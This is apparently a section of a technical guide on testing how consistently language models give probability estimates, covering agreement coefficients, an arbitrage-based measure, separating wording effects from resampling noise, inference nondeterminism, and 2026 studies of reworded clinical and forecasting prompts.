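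The intraclass correlation depends on which cases the tester picks, because it divides the variance between cases by the total variance. Suppose a model's estimates for the same patient vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points. Among patients whose risks have a standard deviation of 25 points, the intraclass correlation is 625 / (625 + 9), or 0.99. If the tester includes only chest-pain patients, whose risks have a standard deviation of four points, it falls to 16 / (16 + 9), or 0.64, even though the model is equally inconsistent in both tests.

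Krippendorff's alpha is another coefficient that works for decisions as well as numbers. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled across cases. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the five patients, alpha is 0.90. Alpha can differ from the plain rate of agreement. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), physicians labeled how treatment choices relate to values such as patient autonomy. Pairs gave the same label 59% of the time, while alpha was 0.53.

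Percent agreement and alpha differ more when one answer dominates. If a model recommends admitting two of 100 patients under one wording and two different patients under another, its decisions agree for 96% of the patients, but alpha is about −0.02. Both measures are useful because percent agreement shows that few decisions change, while alpha shows that the two wordings never agree on whom to admit.

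### A measure based on bets

If prices never moved, a trader who bought a ticket from the model at 12 cents and sold it back at 18 could repeat the trade forever, so any gap between estimates would yield unlimited profit. Paleka and colleagues, who introduced the arbitrage measure to test forecasters, therefore assume a market maker that changes its price as people trade.

The model's estimate is the opening price. A trader who moves the price from p to r receives ln(r / p) dollars if the event occurs and ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) dollars if it does not. One amount is a gain and the other a loss, so trading on a single estimate is risky.

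Now suppose that two equivalent questions have prices p and q. The trader moves both to the same price r. The total profit is then

- ln(r² / (pq)) if the event occurs, and
- ln((1 − r)² / ((1 − p)(1 − q))) if it does not.

Raising r increases the first amount and reduces the second. The profit that the trader can guarantee is the smaller of the two, so it is greatest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

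r / (1 − r) = √(pq) / √((1 − p)(1 − q)),

which puts r halfway between p and q in log-odds. Solving for r gives √(pq) / (√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))). With this value in either profit, the numerator cancels and leaves the arbitrage measure:

V = −2 ln( √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q)) )

If p and q are equal, the sum inside the logarithm is 1 and V is zero. For estimates of 0.50 and 0.60, the sum is √0.30 + √0.20 = 0.9949, so V is about 0.010, a guaranteed profit of one cent. For 0.01 and 0.11, which are also ten percentage points apart, the sum is √0.0011 + √0.8811 = 0.9718, so V is about 0.057. The guaranteed profit is more than five times as large for the second pair because odds of 99 to 1 and about 8 to 1 are very different.

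| Estimates | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | V | Does a 10% threshold separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% and 12% | 3 | 0.32 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12% and 18% | 6 | 0.48 | 0.007 | No |
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 0.41 | 0.010 | No |
| 1% and 11% | 10 | 2.50 | 0.057 | Yes |

Paleka and colleagues count a pair of estimates as inconsistent when V is at least 0.01. Estimates of 9% and 12% fall well below this cutoff, although they lead to different decisions about the woman with chest tightness. V gives little weight to small differences because it grows roughly with the square of the gap between the estimates. A hospital that uses a fixed threshold therefore also needs the flip rate, which is the share of pairs whose estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

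The same argument works for any number of descriptions. For n estimates, V is −n times the logarithm of the sum of two geometric means, that of the probabilities and that of their complements. For the three notes, V is about 0.018. V grows with n, so only sets of the same size can be compared fairly.

V does not measure how much the model's estimates vary on identical text. Paleka and colleagues also offer a statistical test, which divides the gap between estimates p and q by √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)), with a small constant added under the root to avoid dividing by zero. The test allows about as much noise as a forecaster would have if it simulated the world 400 times and counted how often the event occurred. But they chose the number 400 and did not measure it for any model. A tester has to submit the same description more than once to learn how much of a gap is noise.

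### Separating wording effects from resampling noise

The simplest useful model has three parts:

log-odds estimate = case + wording effect + resampling noise

Each estimate is treated as the sum of a case part, a wording effect and noise. The case part is the language model's average estimate for the patient over all equivalent descriptions. The wording effect is the difference between the average estimate for one description and the case part, and noise is the remaining variation. Log-odds suit this sum because they have no upper or lower limit, whereas a probability of 2% cannot drop by five percentage points.

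A study that submits each description once cannot separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat one random example as representative of a whole category. *Brittlebench* ran each version of a question once, so it describes its result as an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

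Suppose the hospital submits each of its three notes four times.

| Description | Four estimates | Mean log-odds | Variance of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentences | 10%, 17%, 11%, 13% | −1.94 | 0.072 |
| Telegraphic | 18%, 22%, 15%, 20% | −1.48 | 0.040 |
| ECG first | 9%, 12%, 8%, 10% | −2.24 | 0.036 |

The variance in each row is the sum of the squared distances from the row's mean, divided by three (one less than the number of estimates). Only noise varies within a row, so the average of the three variances, about 0.05, estimates the noise variance. Its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.22.

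The variance of the three means is 0.147. Some of this is still noise, because averaging four estimates leaves a quarter of the noise variance, 0.05 / 4, or about 0.012. Subtracting that leaves a variance of 0.135 for the wording effect, which is a standard deviation of 0.37.

The mean of the three means is −1.89, which corresponds to 13%. One standard deviation either side of that value covers roughly 9.5% to 18% for the wording effect and 11% to 16% for noise. For this patient, the choice of note affects the estimate more than random variation between runs does. If the hospital had submitted each note once, it could have expected a variance of about 0.185 between the three estimates and might have attributed all of it to wording.

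If the wording effect is small, the subtraction can give a negative number. Testers then report zero, but this does not prove perfect invariance. Potash used a similar correction to separate persistent errors from noise in seven models. He points out that replacing negative values with zero biases the result upwards when the true value is near zero, so he relies on whether the confidence interval excludes zero.

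In this example, means this far apart would occur in only about 0.3% of such tests if the wording had no effect, but three descriptions are too few to measure the size of the effect precisely. Assuming normal distributions, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the effect runs from about 0.17 to 2.4. If the hospital repeated the test with 50 patients and averaged the variances, it could estimate a typical wording effect to within about 15%.

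With many patients, the hospital can also estimate how much the cases themselves differ. Each patient's overall mean covers three descriptions and 12 estimates, so the variance of these means includes a third of the wording variance and a twelfth of the noise variance. If the means have a variance of 1.00, subtracting 0.135 / 3 for wording and 0.05 / 12 for noise leaves 0.95 for differences between cases. For a single estimate, about 84% of the variance then comes from the case (an intraclass correlation), 12% from the wording and 4% from noise.

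These calculations need no special software if every description has the same number of repeats. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that for such balanced designs, simple averages of squares give the same answer as restricted maximum likelihood, the standard method in statistical packages. The software is needed when the data are unbalanced, for example because refusals left some descriptions with fewer repeats.

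The model above gives every patient separate wording effects. If the hospital uses the same three styles for every patient, it can split each effect into two parts, as Messing (2026) does in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The first is the shift that a style causes in the estimates for all patients, such as the ten-point shift in the table of five patients. The second is the shift that depends on the patient, which no general correction can remove.

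Some studies measure random noise and the effect of wording in separate experiments. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) runs one prompt with ten random seeds to measure noise, then runs 30 wordings at temperature zero, where the model picks the most probable token at each step. This takes fewer model calls, but it measures the effect of wording on a single answer, which may differ from its effect on the average answer that users receive. Messing explains that temperature zero only hides a model's uncertainty, and that over a long chain of reasoning it can lock in an early choice that most other runs would not make.

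### Comparing with the unchanged text

Every test needs a retest baseline, the variation that appears when the same text is submitted again. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this baseline for models that grade other models' output, though they tested decisions and ratings rather than probabilities. They gave 25 of these models 880 items, each with two versions of the instructions, and submitted each version twice. For each model, they then subtracted the rate of agreement between answers to identical text from the rate of agreement between answers to the two versions.

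When Llama 3.3 70B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it repeated its rating 99% of the time on identical text and 77% of the time after a rewording, a drop of 22 percentage points. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the rates were 67% and 62%, a drop of five points. The smaller drop does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek is less sensitive to wording. A model that often changes its rating of identical text has less agreement left to lose, so subtracting the two rates can make a noisy model look robust. In a pilot that Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded, a wrong setting had lowered agreement on identical text to 86%, which hid the whole wording effect. They now draw no conclusion when that agreement is below 90%.

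The variance model avoids this ceiling because the noise variance can grow without limiting how large the measured wording effect can be. A noisier language model still needs more repeats for the same precision.

### Changing the case on purpose

A model that always gave the same estimate would pass every comparison so far, so a test also needs a case whose facts have changed. Kunievsky and Evans (2025) say in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that a model that understands its users must respond the same way to prompts with the same intent and differently to prompts with different intents.

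In the first version of JudgeSense, the correct answer always came first in tasks with two candidate answers, so a judge that answered "A" every time looked perfect. Most judges scored 100% for consistency because of this layout. The researchers withdrew that version and then presented each pair in both orders.

Suppose the hospital tests the model by changing the woman's ECG result to abnormal. If her average estimate rises from 13% to 70%, it moves by 2.7 in log-odds, more than seven times the standard deviation of the wording effect. If it rises only to 15%, it moves by less than half that standard deviation, so the ECG affects the estimate less than style does.

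An abnormal ECG is an easy test, so the tester should also try a milder change, ideally the smallest one that would matter to a doctor. The size of the change affects the result. For example, Kunievsky and Evans report the share of variation that comes from intent. This share would rise if they picked intents that were further apart, just as an intraclass correlation rises when the patients are more varied.

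### How many cases and wordings

A test that finds no wording effect may have been too small to detect one. The usual check is to calculate the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 times the standard error for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this for each combination of judge and task. Of the 87 combinations that met their 90% rule, 36 had an estimated effect below this minimum. They describe these results as uninformative rather than as evidence of stability.

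With the variances from the worked example, comparing two styles across 50 patients would reliably detect a shared shift of about 0.21 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points for estimates near 13%. Detecting half that shift would take about 200 patients.

Adding more cases does not make up for using too few wordings. If a test uses one instruction for 10,000 patients, any shift the instruction causes affects all 10,000 estimates and does not average out. In Messing's simulations, ordinary confidence intervals shrink as cases are added, so they contain the true value less and less often.

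Measured consistency can also depend on whether people or models wrote the paraphrases. Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 paraphrases written by people and 7,295 written by models. On three of their four datasets, the older language model RoBERTa was more consistent on the model-written paraphrases, which stayed closer to the original wording. A test that uses only model-written paraphrases may therefore overstate a model's consistency.

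Repeats of one patient's notes are not independent evidence about other patients, so both Potash and Bellibatlu et al. calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole cases, keeping all the answers for a case together. Models from the same company are also not independent. Seven of the 25 models used as judges came from one company, and treating each company's models as one group made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. Two of the four wording effects then no longer clearly exceeded the size that the researchers had set as meaningful.

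### Rounded and extreme estimates

When a model gives probabilities in multiples of five, rounding usually hides a two-point shift in the underlying estimate, but about two times in five it turns the shift into a five-point jump. The average gap over many varied cases can still be right, but the gap for a single case is unreliable.

Rounding can also hide noise. A model that outputs 10% in all four repeats appears to have no resampling noise, even if its token probabilities vary. If a reworded note then gets 15% four times, the wording appears to have a five-point effect, when the real effect may be much smaller. In log-odds, the step from 5% to 10% is 0.75 and the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20, so rounding creates more apparent inconsistency among low-risk patients.

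A tester can check whether a model is rounding its estimates by listing the distinct values it gives. Asking for one decimal place may help, but a model can still round and answer "15.0%". Token probabilities, when available, offer a rough check.

Estimates of 0% and 100% cause another problem, because their log-odds are infinite. The usual solution is clipping, which replaces every estimate beyond a chosen limit with that limit. Potash clipped at 1% and 99%, which affected 6.6% to 9.6% of each model's answers. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the average gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 0.26 to 0.37, while no other model's changed by more than 0.02. Gemini gave the most answers of exactly 0% or 100%, so its average gap depended heavily on the arbitrary choice of limits.

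Clipping at 1% also erases the difference between a risk of one in 100 and one in 10,000. For rare events, such as the failure of a safety system, the limit has to be well below the smallest probability that matters. The arbitrage measure is less sensitive to estimates of 0% or 100%. It is about 0.05 for estimates of 0% and 5%, and becomes infinite only if one estimate is 0% and the other is 100%.

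### A test protocol

The following steps combine these measures and controls. The numbers suit a first test of a model that estimates risks for individual cases.

1. **Define the question.** Write down the event, the period and any decision threshold. Decide how large a shift would matter before seeing results.
2. **Choose at least 50 cases** from the population in which the model will be used, and include some near the threshold.
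3. **Prepare three or more equivalent descriptions of each case.** Start each rewrite from the original, use more than one source and check the facts against a list.
4. **Prepare a changed version of each case.** Alter one relevant fact and record the direction in which the estimate should move. Use a mild change for some cases and a strong one for others.
5. **Fix everything else.** Messing advises keeping the task, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method the same across wordings. Record the exact model version and settings.
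6. **Run a pilot on about ten cases.** Look for rounding, refusals and answers that the program misreads. Use the pilot's variances to decide how many cases, descriptions and repeats the full test needs.
7. **Submit every description four times,** in separate conversations and in random order, so that a change in the service during the test does not affect only one wording. With 50 cases, three descriptions and one changed version, this takes 800 calls.
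8. **Keep refusals and unreadable answers separate.** A model that refuses every time has not given a stable estimate.
9. **Estimate the noise and the wording effect in log-odds.** Average the variances over cases, subtract the noise left in each mean, and resample whole cases to get confidence intervals. Repeat the calculation with at least one other clipping limit.
10. **Compare the wording effect with the response to the changed cases.** If a milder but relevant change moves the estimate less than a typical rewording does, the model is not precise enough to distinguish such cases from a single description.
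11. **Report the results in units that users understand.** Give the average shift in percentage points with and without its sign, the flip rate for rewordings beside the flip rate for identical text, and the largest gap together with the two descriptions that produced it.

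## What happens when the same text is submitted again

When the hospital submitted its full-sentence note four times, the model gave 10%, 17%, 11% and 13%. The text was identical each time, so the differences are resampling noise. Some of this noise is deliberate, because models are designed to generate text partly at random. The rest comes from the servers that run the model and from the provider's changes to the service.

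### Random choice of tokens

The software draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model computes. At temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that, for the number in its estimate, the model gives "10" a probability of 50%, "15" 30% and "20" 20%. At a temperature of 1, the software uses these probabilities as they are. At 0.5, it squares and rescales them, which raises the probability of "10" to 66%. At zero, it takes the most probable token, so the estimate is 10% every time.

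Setting the temperature to zero therefore changes the estimate as well as the noise. In this example, the average answer at a temperature of 1 is 13.5%, and half of the answers are above the hospital's 10% threshold, while none are above it at temperature zero.

Testers can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that the software repeats the same draws. But as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the randomness of sampling, not numerical differences between runs.

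Random draws matter more when a model reasons before it answers. An early draw might determine whether the reasoning starts with the woman's diabetes or with her normal ECG, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that start. Most of the noise then comes from the reasoning rather than the choice of the final digits.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A model can give different answers to the same text even at temperature zero, because computers round numbers after each step and the order of the steps affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits.

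Servers change the order of additions when traffic changes. To save time, they process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software splits up its calculations differently for batches of different sizes. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, identifies this as the main reason model services give varying answers at temperature zero. The company points out that repeating exactly the same batch gives exactly the same result, which is evidence against an older explanation that the variation comes from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Users see variation because they cannot control how many other people are sending requests.

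To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the standard calculations with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds, compared with 26 seconds for the standard calculations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt batch-invariant calculations.

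Both birthplaces are correct, so different texts do not always mean different answers. But small differences can grow in long chains of reasoning. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 server setups that differed in batch size and in the type and number of graphics processors. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups. For a Qwen model of the same size that did not produce long reasoning, it was under 2 points. On a set of 500 problems, the DeepSeek model's standard deviation was only 1 point, partly because changes on individual problems average out. The variation almost disappeared with 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven significant digits.

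Output length explains much of the difference between the two kinds of model. If rounding had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing each token, it would change at least one token in a 100-token answer about 10% of the time, and in a 5,000-token chain of reasoning more than 99% of the time.

Numerical differences also affect estimates that testers read directly from token probabilities. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the probability of the word "know" after the same preceding text was 49.8% in one run and 46.6% in another, where "have" became slightly more probable and the answers diverged. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters in *Beyond Reproducibility*. The shifts were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. A tester who reads a 12% risk from the probability of "Yes" should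 therefore submit the text more than once, even though this method uses no random draw.

### Changes to the service

A provider can also change the model while keeping its name. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, warn that "GPT-5.4" is an alias and that the version behind it can change without notice. They expect their prompts to give different numbers if run again later. Their main test also let the model search the web, so changes in search results could affect the numbers too. They repeated the study with Gemma 4, an open-weight model, on a university computer without web search, which avoids both problems.

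The following table shows which causes remain at temperature zero.

| Cause of variation | At temperature zero | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Disappears | A fixed seed also works |
| Rounding that depends on batch size | Remains | Batch-invariant calculations |
| Rounding that depends on hardware | Remains | Identical hardware; 32-bit numbers nearly remove it |
| Changes to the model or service | Remains | A fixed model on the tester's own servers |

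Long reasoning can amplify all of these, because one changed token can send the rest of the text in another direction.

### Why estimates near 50% vary most

In an early test of repeated estimates, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, all now several generations old, for the probability of events such as rain on a random day in England in 2025. Each prompt was submitted five times at a temperature of 1, with instructions to reply only with a number. Estimates varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%. Estimates from the larger models varied less.

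Psychologists had already found this pattern in people. One theory that predicts it is the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu and two colleagues proposed in 2020 to explain why people's probability judgments are incoherent. According to this theory, people have no direct access to their underlying probability for an event, θ. They imagine N cases and count the number x in which the event happens. They then combine this count with a prior expectation that pulls the answer towards 50%. In the simplest version, the prior has the same effect as adding β imagined cases in which the event happens and β in which it does not. The answer is

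estimate = (x + β) / (N + 2β)

The count x varies from one occasion to the next like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, with mean Nθ and variance Nθ(1 − θ). The mean and variance of the estimate are therefore

mean = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

variance = Nθ(1 − θ) / (N + 2β)²

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at 50% and falls to zero at both ends, which produces the upside-down U.

Suppose someone's underlying probability for an event is 10%, N = 10 and β = 1. The answer is 1/12, or 8%, if the event happens in none of the ten imagined cases, 17% if it happens in one, and 25% if it happens in two. The average answer is (1 + 1)/12, or 17%. The variance is 0.9/144, or 0.00625, so the standard deviation is 7.9 percentage points. The next table compares this case with others.

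| Underlying probability | Imagined cases (N) | Average answer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 16.7% | 7.9 points |
| 50% | 10 | 50.0% | 13.2 points |
| 10% | 100 | 10.8% | 2.9 points |
| 50% | 100 | 50.0% | 4.9 points |

Imagining more cases reduces both the noise and the pull towards 50%. Similarly, Zhu and Griffiths found that the larger language models' estimates varied less and were pulled less towards 50%.

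The noise is smaller at 10% than at 50% in percentage points but not in log-odds, where the standard deviation for ten imagined cases is about 0.57 at both probabilities. A model's estimates for low-risk patients can therefore look steady in percentage points when they are as noisy in log-odds as its estimates near 50%. This is another reason to use log-odds when separating noise from wording effects.

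The upside-down U is weak evidence that language models work like the Bayesian Sampler, because any estimates confined between 0% and 100% have little room to vary when their average is close to either end. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which people miscount some of the imagined cases, also fits the results. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because of a mathematical parallel between predicting the next word and Bayesian inference. Their experiment did not test whether a language model does anything like imagining cases.

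### A repeat test with 6,075 prompts

The largest of the recent repeat tests is by Graham and colleagues. They had GPT-5.4 play the role of particular chief financial officers and predict how each one had rated their optimism about the US economy in a survey, from 0 to 100. The prompts covered 6,075 real answers from 2002 to 2025. Each prompt gave a date, a description of the company and, where available, the executive's earlier answers.

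The researchers submitted every prompt three times in runs that began in April 2026. About 96% of the variance in the scores was between prompts, and about 4% was between repeats of the same prompt. On average, the three answers to a prompt had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

These results show that a recent model can repeat a numerical judgment closely, but the judgments were optimism scores rather than probabilities. The setup also favoured stability, because the prompts included each executive's earlier answers and the model's own earlier predictions for that executive, which gave it numbers to stay close to. The 96% also depends on how much the cases differ, and the scores vary widely here because the survey answers span more than two decades of booms and recessions.

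Among executives answering the survey for the first time in the same quarter, the model's scores had a spread of roughly four points, about one-fourth that of the real answers. If repeats of those prompts also varied by 2.2 points, noise would make up a fifth or more of the variance in the model's scores within that group. A hospital comparing similar chest-pain patients is closer to this situation than to the full survey.

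### Medical advice on two occasions

Two studies from July 2026 tested whether chatbots gave patients the same advice twice, but they recorded recommendations, not probabilities. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) submitted 150 questions about breathing problems and lung disease to three chatbots between 1 and 5 July, and again between 11 and 15 July. Respiratory physicians compared each pair of answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They counted a pair as consistent if both would lead the patient to do the same thing, even if the wording differed.

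Most of the same researchers used a similar method, on the same dates, to test questions about depression in older people. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 90 questions and repeated 30 of them. The last column of the table shows how often the recommended urgency changed by at least two levels on a five-level scale, or switched between emergency care and routine or home care.

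| Study | Chatbot | Consistent pairs | Major change in urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 1.3% |
| Respiratory | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 3.3% |
| Respiratory | Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Depression | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 90.0% | 3.3% |
| Depression | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Depression | Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro) | 73.3% | 13.3% |

ChatGPT gave consistent answers to 27 of the 30 depression questions (95% interval 74% to 97%), and Doubao to 22 (56% to 86%). The study is too small to show that advice about depression is less stable than advice about breathing problems.

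By design, a third of the questions in each study required immediate emergency or crisis care, so the rates do not show how often ordinary users would get conflicting advice.

The gap between the two rounds also makes the cause of the changes uncertain. Xiao and colleagues used the public websites for the respiratory study, where they could not see or set the temperature, the hidden instructions or the exact version of the model. They therefore do not attribute the differences to random sampling alone. Submitting the questions several times within each round would have let them estimate how much the answers vary from sampling.

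### Why an hour of repeats can miss some of the variation

If a service changes over hours or days, repeated requests made close together run under similar conditions. Traffic is similar, so batch sizes are too, and the provider is less likely to have changed the model between requests.

Suppose the hospital model's estimates vary within any hour with a standard deviation of 0.22 in log-odds, and their average also shifts from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the hospital makes ten repeats in one hour, it will calculate a standard error of 0.22 / √10, or 0.07. But the daily shift affects all ten repeats equally, so it does not average out. The uncertainty about the model's long-run average is actually √(0.07² + 0.15²), or 0.17. A thousand repeats in that hour could not reduce it below 0.15, but one repeat on each of ten days would reduce it to about 0.08.

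Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for such shifts in a fixed version of GPT-4o. They gave it the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, at a temperature of 1, and collected 6,930 scored answers. The average score showed no steady rise or fall. But when they averaged each group of ten scores, they found six repeating cycles, lasting from about nine hours to a week, and attributed 20.3% of the variance in the averages to them. They suggest that providers may cut computing costs at busy times in ways that make answers worse.

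The study's data give only weak support for these cycles. Individual scores, which ran from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.26, so random sampling alone should give averages of ten scores a variance of 0.26² / 10, or 0.0068. The variance calculated from the reported results was about 0.0069, which leaves almost no variation to attribute to time. The search also covered about 88 possible cycle lengths, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so about four would be expected to pass the test by chance. A small real effect could still be present, but the study does not establish one. It also measured accuracy on a single problem, not probability estimates.

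Tschisgale and Wulff recommend spreading repeats evenly over at least a full week, with several at each time. This is sensible even if the cycles are not real, because it would also reveal changes that follow no cycle, such as an update to the model.

### Comparison with people

In the psychology experiments that Zhu and Griffiths review, people also gave different probabilities for the same event on different occasions without learning anything new. Their choices between gambles changed over short periods too. The similarity the study reports between people and language models is in the pattern of variation, which is greatest near 50%, so it does not show whether a doctor or a current model would give steadier estimates for the same patient.

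Agreement between the two doctors in the respiratory study also doesn't show whether a doctor would judge the same patient the same way twice, because neither was asked to do that. The two physicians independently rated the urgency of the chatbots' advice, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. ChatGPT's recommended urgency in the two rounds had a kappa of 0.86. These figures are not directly comparable, because the physicians rated the same text using a shared scoring manual, while ChatGPT wrote new advice each time.

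For a fair comparison, the same doctor would have to estimate the risk for the same patients twice, far enough apart to forget the first answers. A doctor who remembers writing 12% can write it again, so short gaps are misleading. A model that starts a new conversation without a memory function has no access to its earlier answers, but the hospital should still spread its repeats over several days.

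## What happens when a case is reworded

Rewording a case can change a model's estimate more than rerunning the same text does, but studies from 2026 disagree about how large the effect is. Small models often change their answers to medical questions when the questions are reworded, while three of the strongest models of early 2026 changed their clinical choices little more than they did when given the same text again. Most of these studies recorded answers or choices, and only a few measured probabilities.

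### Seven current models and three ways of asking

Potash measured probabilities in October 2026. In one of his test items, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, and a table shows how often each source has been right before. The correct probability that the plant will close is 30.7%. A model can also reach this answer in steps. One source, a newspaper, has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the calculated answer is

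0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash measured the gap between the model's direct answer and the answer calculated from its responses about the four parts. Other items involved a faulty pump, a table of battery tests and invented claims consisting of several statements. Some items gave every rate as a number, while others used only phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful".

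All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. For 57 items, Potash worded the question in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". The rest of the text, including the description of the case, stayed the same, so this was a mild test.

The next table shows the standard deviation of the gap across the three wordings, in log-odds. The last column shows the typical size of the gap that persisted under all three.

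| Model | Variation, all items | Rates given as numbers | Rates given in words | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

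Near 50%, a variation of 0.16 is about 4 percentage points and one of 0.64 is about 15. These figures describe variation in the gap, which combines at least five answers that can each vary, rather than in a single estimate. If Haiku's direct and calculated answers varied independently and by the same amount, each would have a standard deviation of 0.64 / √2, or about 0.45.

If one wording raised both the direct and the calculated answer by 0.3, the shifts would cancel out, and the measure would not detect the effect of the wording because the gap between the answers would stay the same. The variation also includes resampling noise. The figures could therefore be too high or too low, so a hospital cannot use them to predict how far rewording a note would move a patient's estimate.

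The persistent gap was clearly above zero for Haiku, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT, although GPT's was small. The gap differed mostly from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove it. DeepSeek's gap varied less across wordings than most other models' gaps did, but its persistent gap was among the largest. This is because DeepSeek got most items almost exactly right and was consistently wrong on a few.

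Large gaps predicted less accurate answers. When the gap was above 0.5, the models' direct answers were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth, in log-odds, as when it was 0.1 or less. For Gemini, the average error rose from 0.41 to 1.68. The gap doesn't show which of the two answers is better. When it was large, the calculated answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. GPT and Opus had too few large gaps to tell. Potash did not report whether answers that vary more across wordings are also less accurate.

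### Probabilities that mostly survived a paraphrase

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (July 2026) comes closer to measuring the shift in a single estimate. It tested two small OpenAI models, from 2024 and 2025, on invented scenarios whose exact probabilities are known. Each scenario had three possible states, such as urgent or routine. The paper used the models' token probabilities to produce the estimates, after applying a correction fitted on other scenarios.

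The study compared each model's estimates before and after a paraphrase, twice for each of 24 scenarios. The 2025 model's estimates stayed within a preset limit in 45 of 48 comparisons, and the 2024 model's did so in all 48. When the study replaced one piece of evidence with a contradictory one, the estimates moved in the right direction in 23 of 24 runs for the 2025 model and in all 24 for the 2024 model, so the models were not simply ignoring the text.

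In the study's main experiment, differences between repeated samples made up less than 2% of the squared error for both models. The main weakness is the small number of scenarios, since even 24 without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 12%. The scenarios were also more orderly than a doctor's notes.

### Clinical choices that rewording rarely changed

Chandak and colleagues compared rewording a case with resubmitting it. They recorded choices, not probabilities. Each of their 50 cases offers two medically reasonable options that favour different values. In one, a doctor must decide whether to keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. The researchers reworded only the phrases that expressed values, such as a patient's wishes, at five levels, aiming to change between 20% and 100% of the words. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then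 chose an option ten times for each version, at a temperature of 1.

| Version of the case | Choices that differed from the model's usual one |
|---|---|
| Identical text | 3% |
| Reworded | Below 9% at every level |
| Values reversed | 23% |

The difference between rewording and resubmission was not statistically significant (p = 0.58). The choices changed much more often when the researchers reversed the values, for example by making a patient who preferred one treatment prefer the other.

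This is good evidence against a large wording effect across all the cases, but a few of them could still show a large effect. The significance test compares ranks, and models that nearly always repeat their choice have a flip rate of zero in most cases, with or without rewording. A few cases with many changed choices could therefore raise the average from 3% towards 9% without changing the ranks much. On the other hand, the 3% is probably slightly too low, because the researchers determined each model's usual choice from the same ten runs they compared with it.

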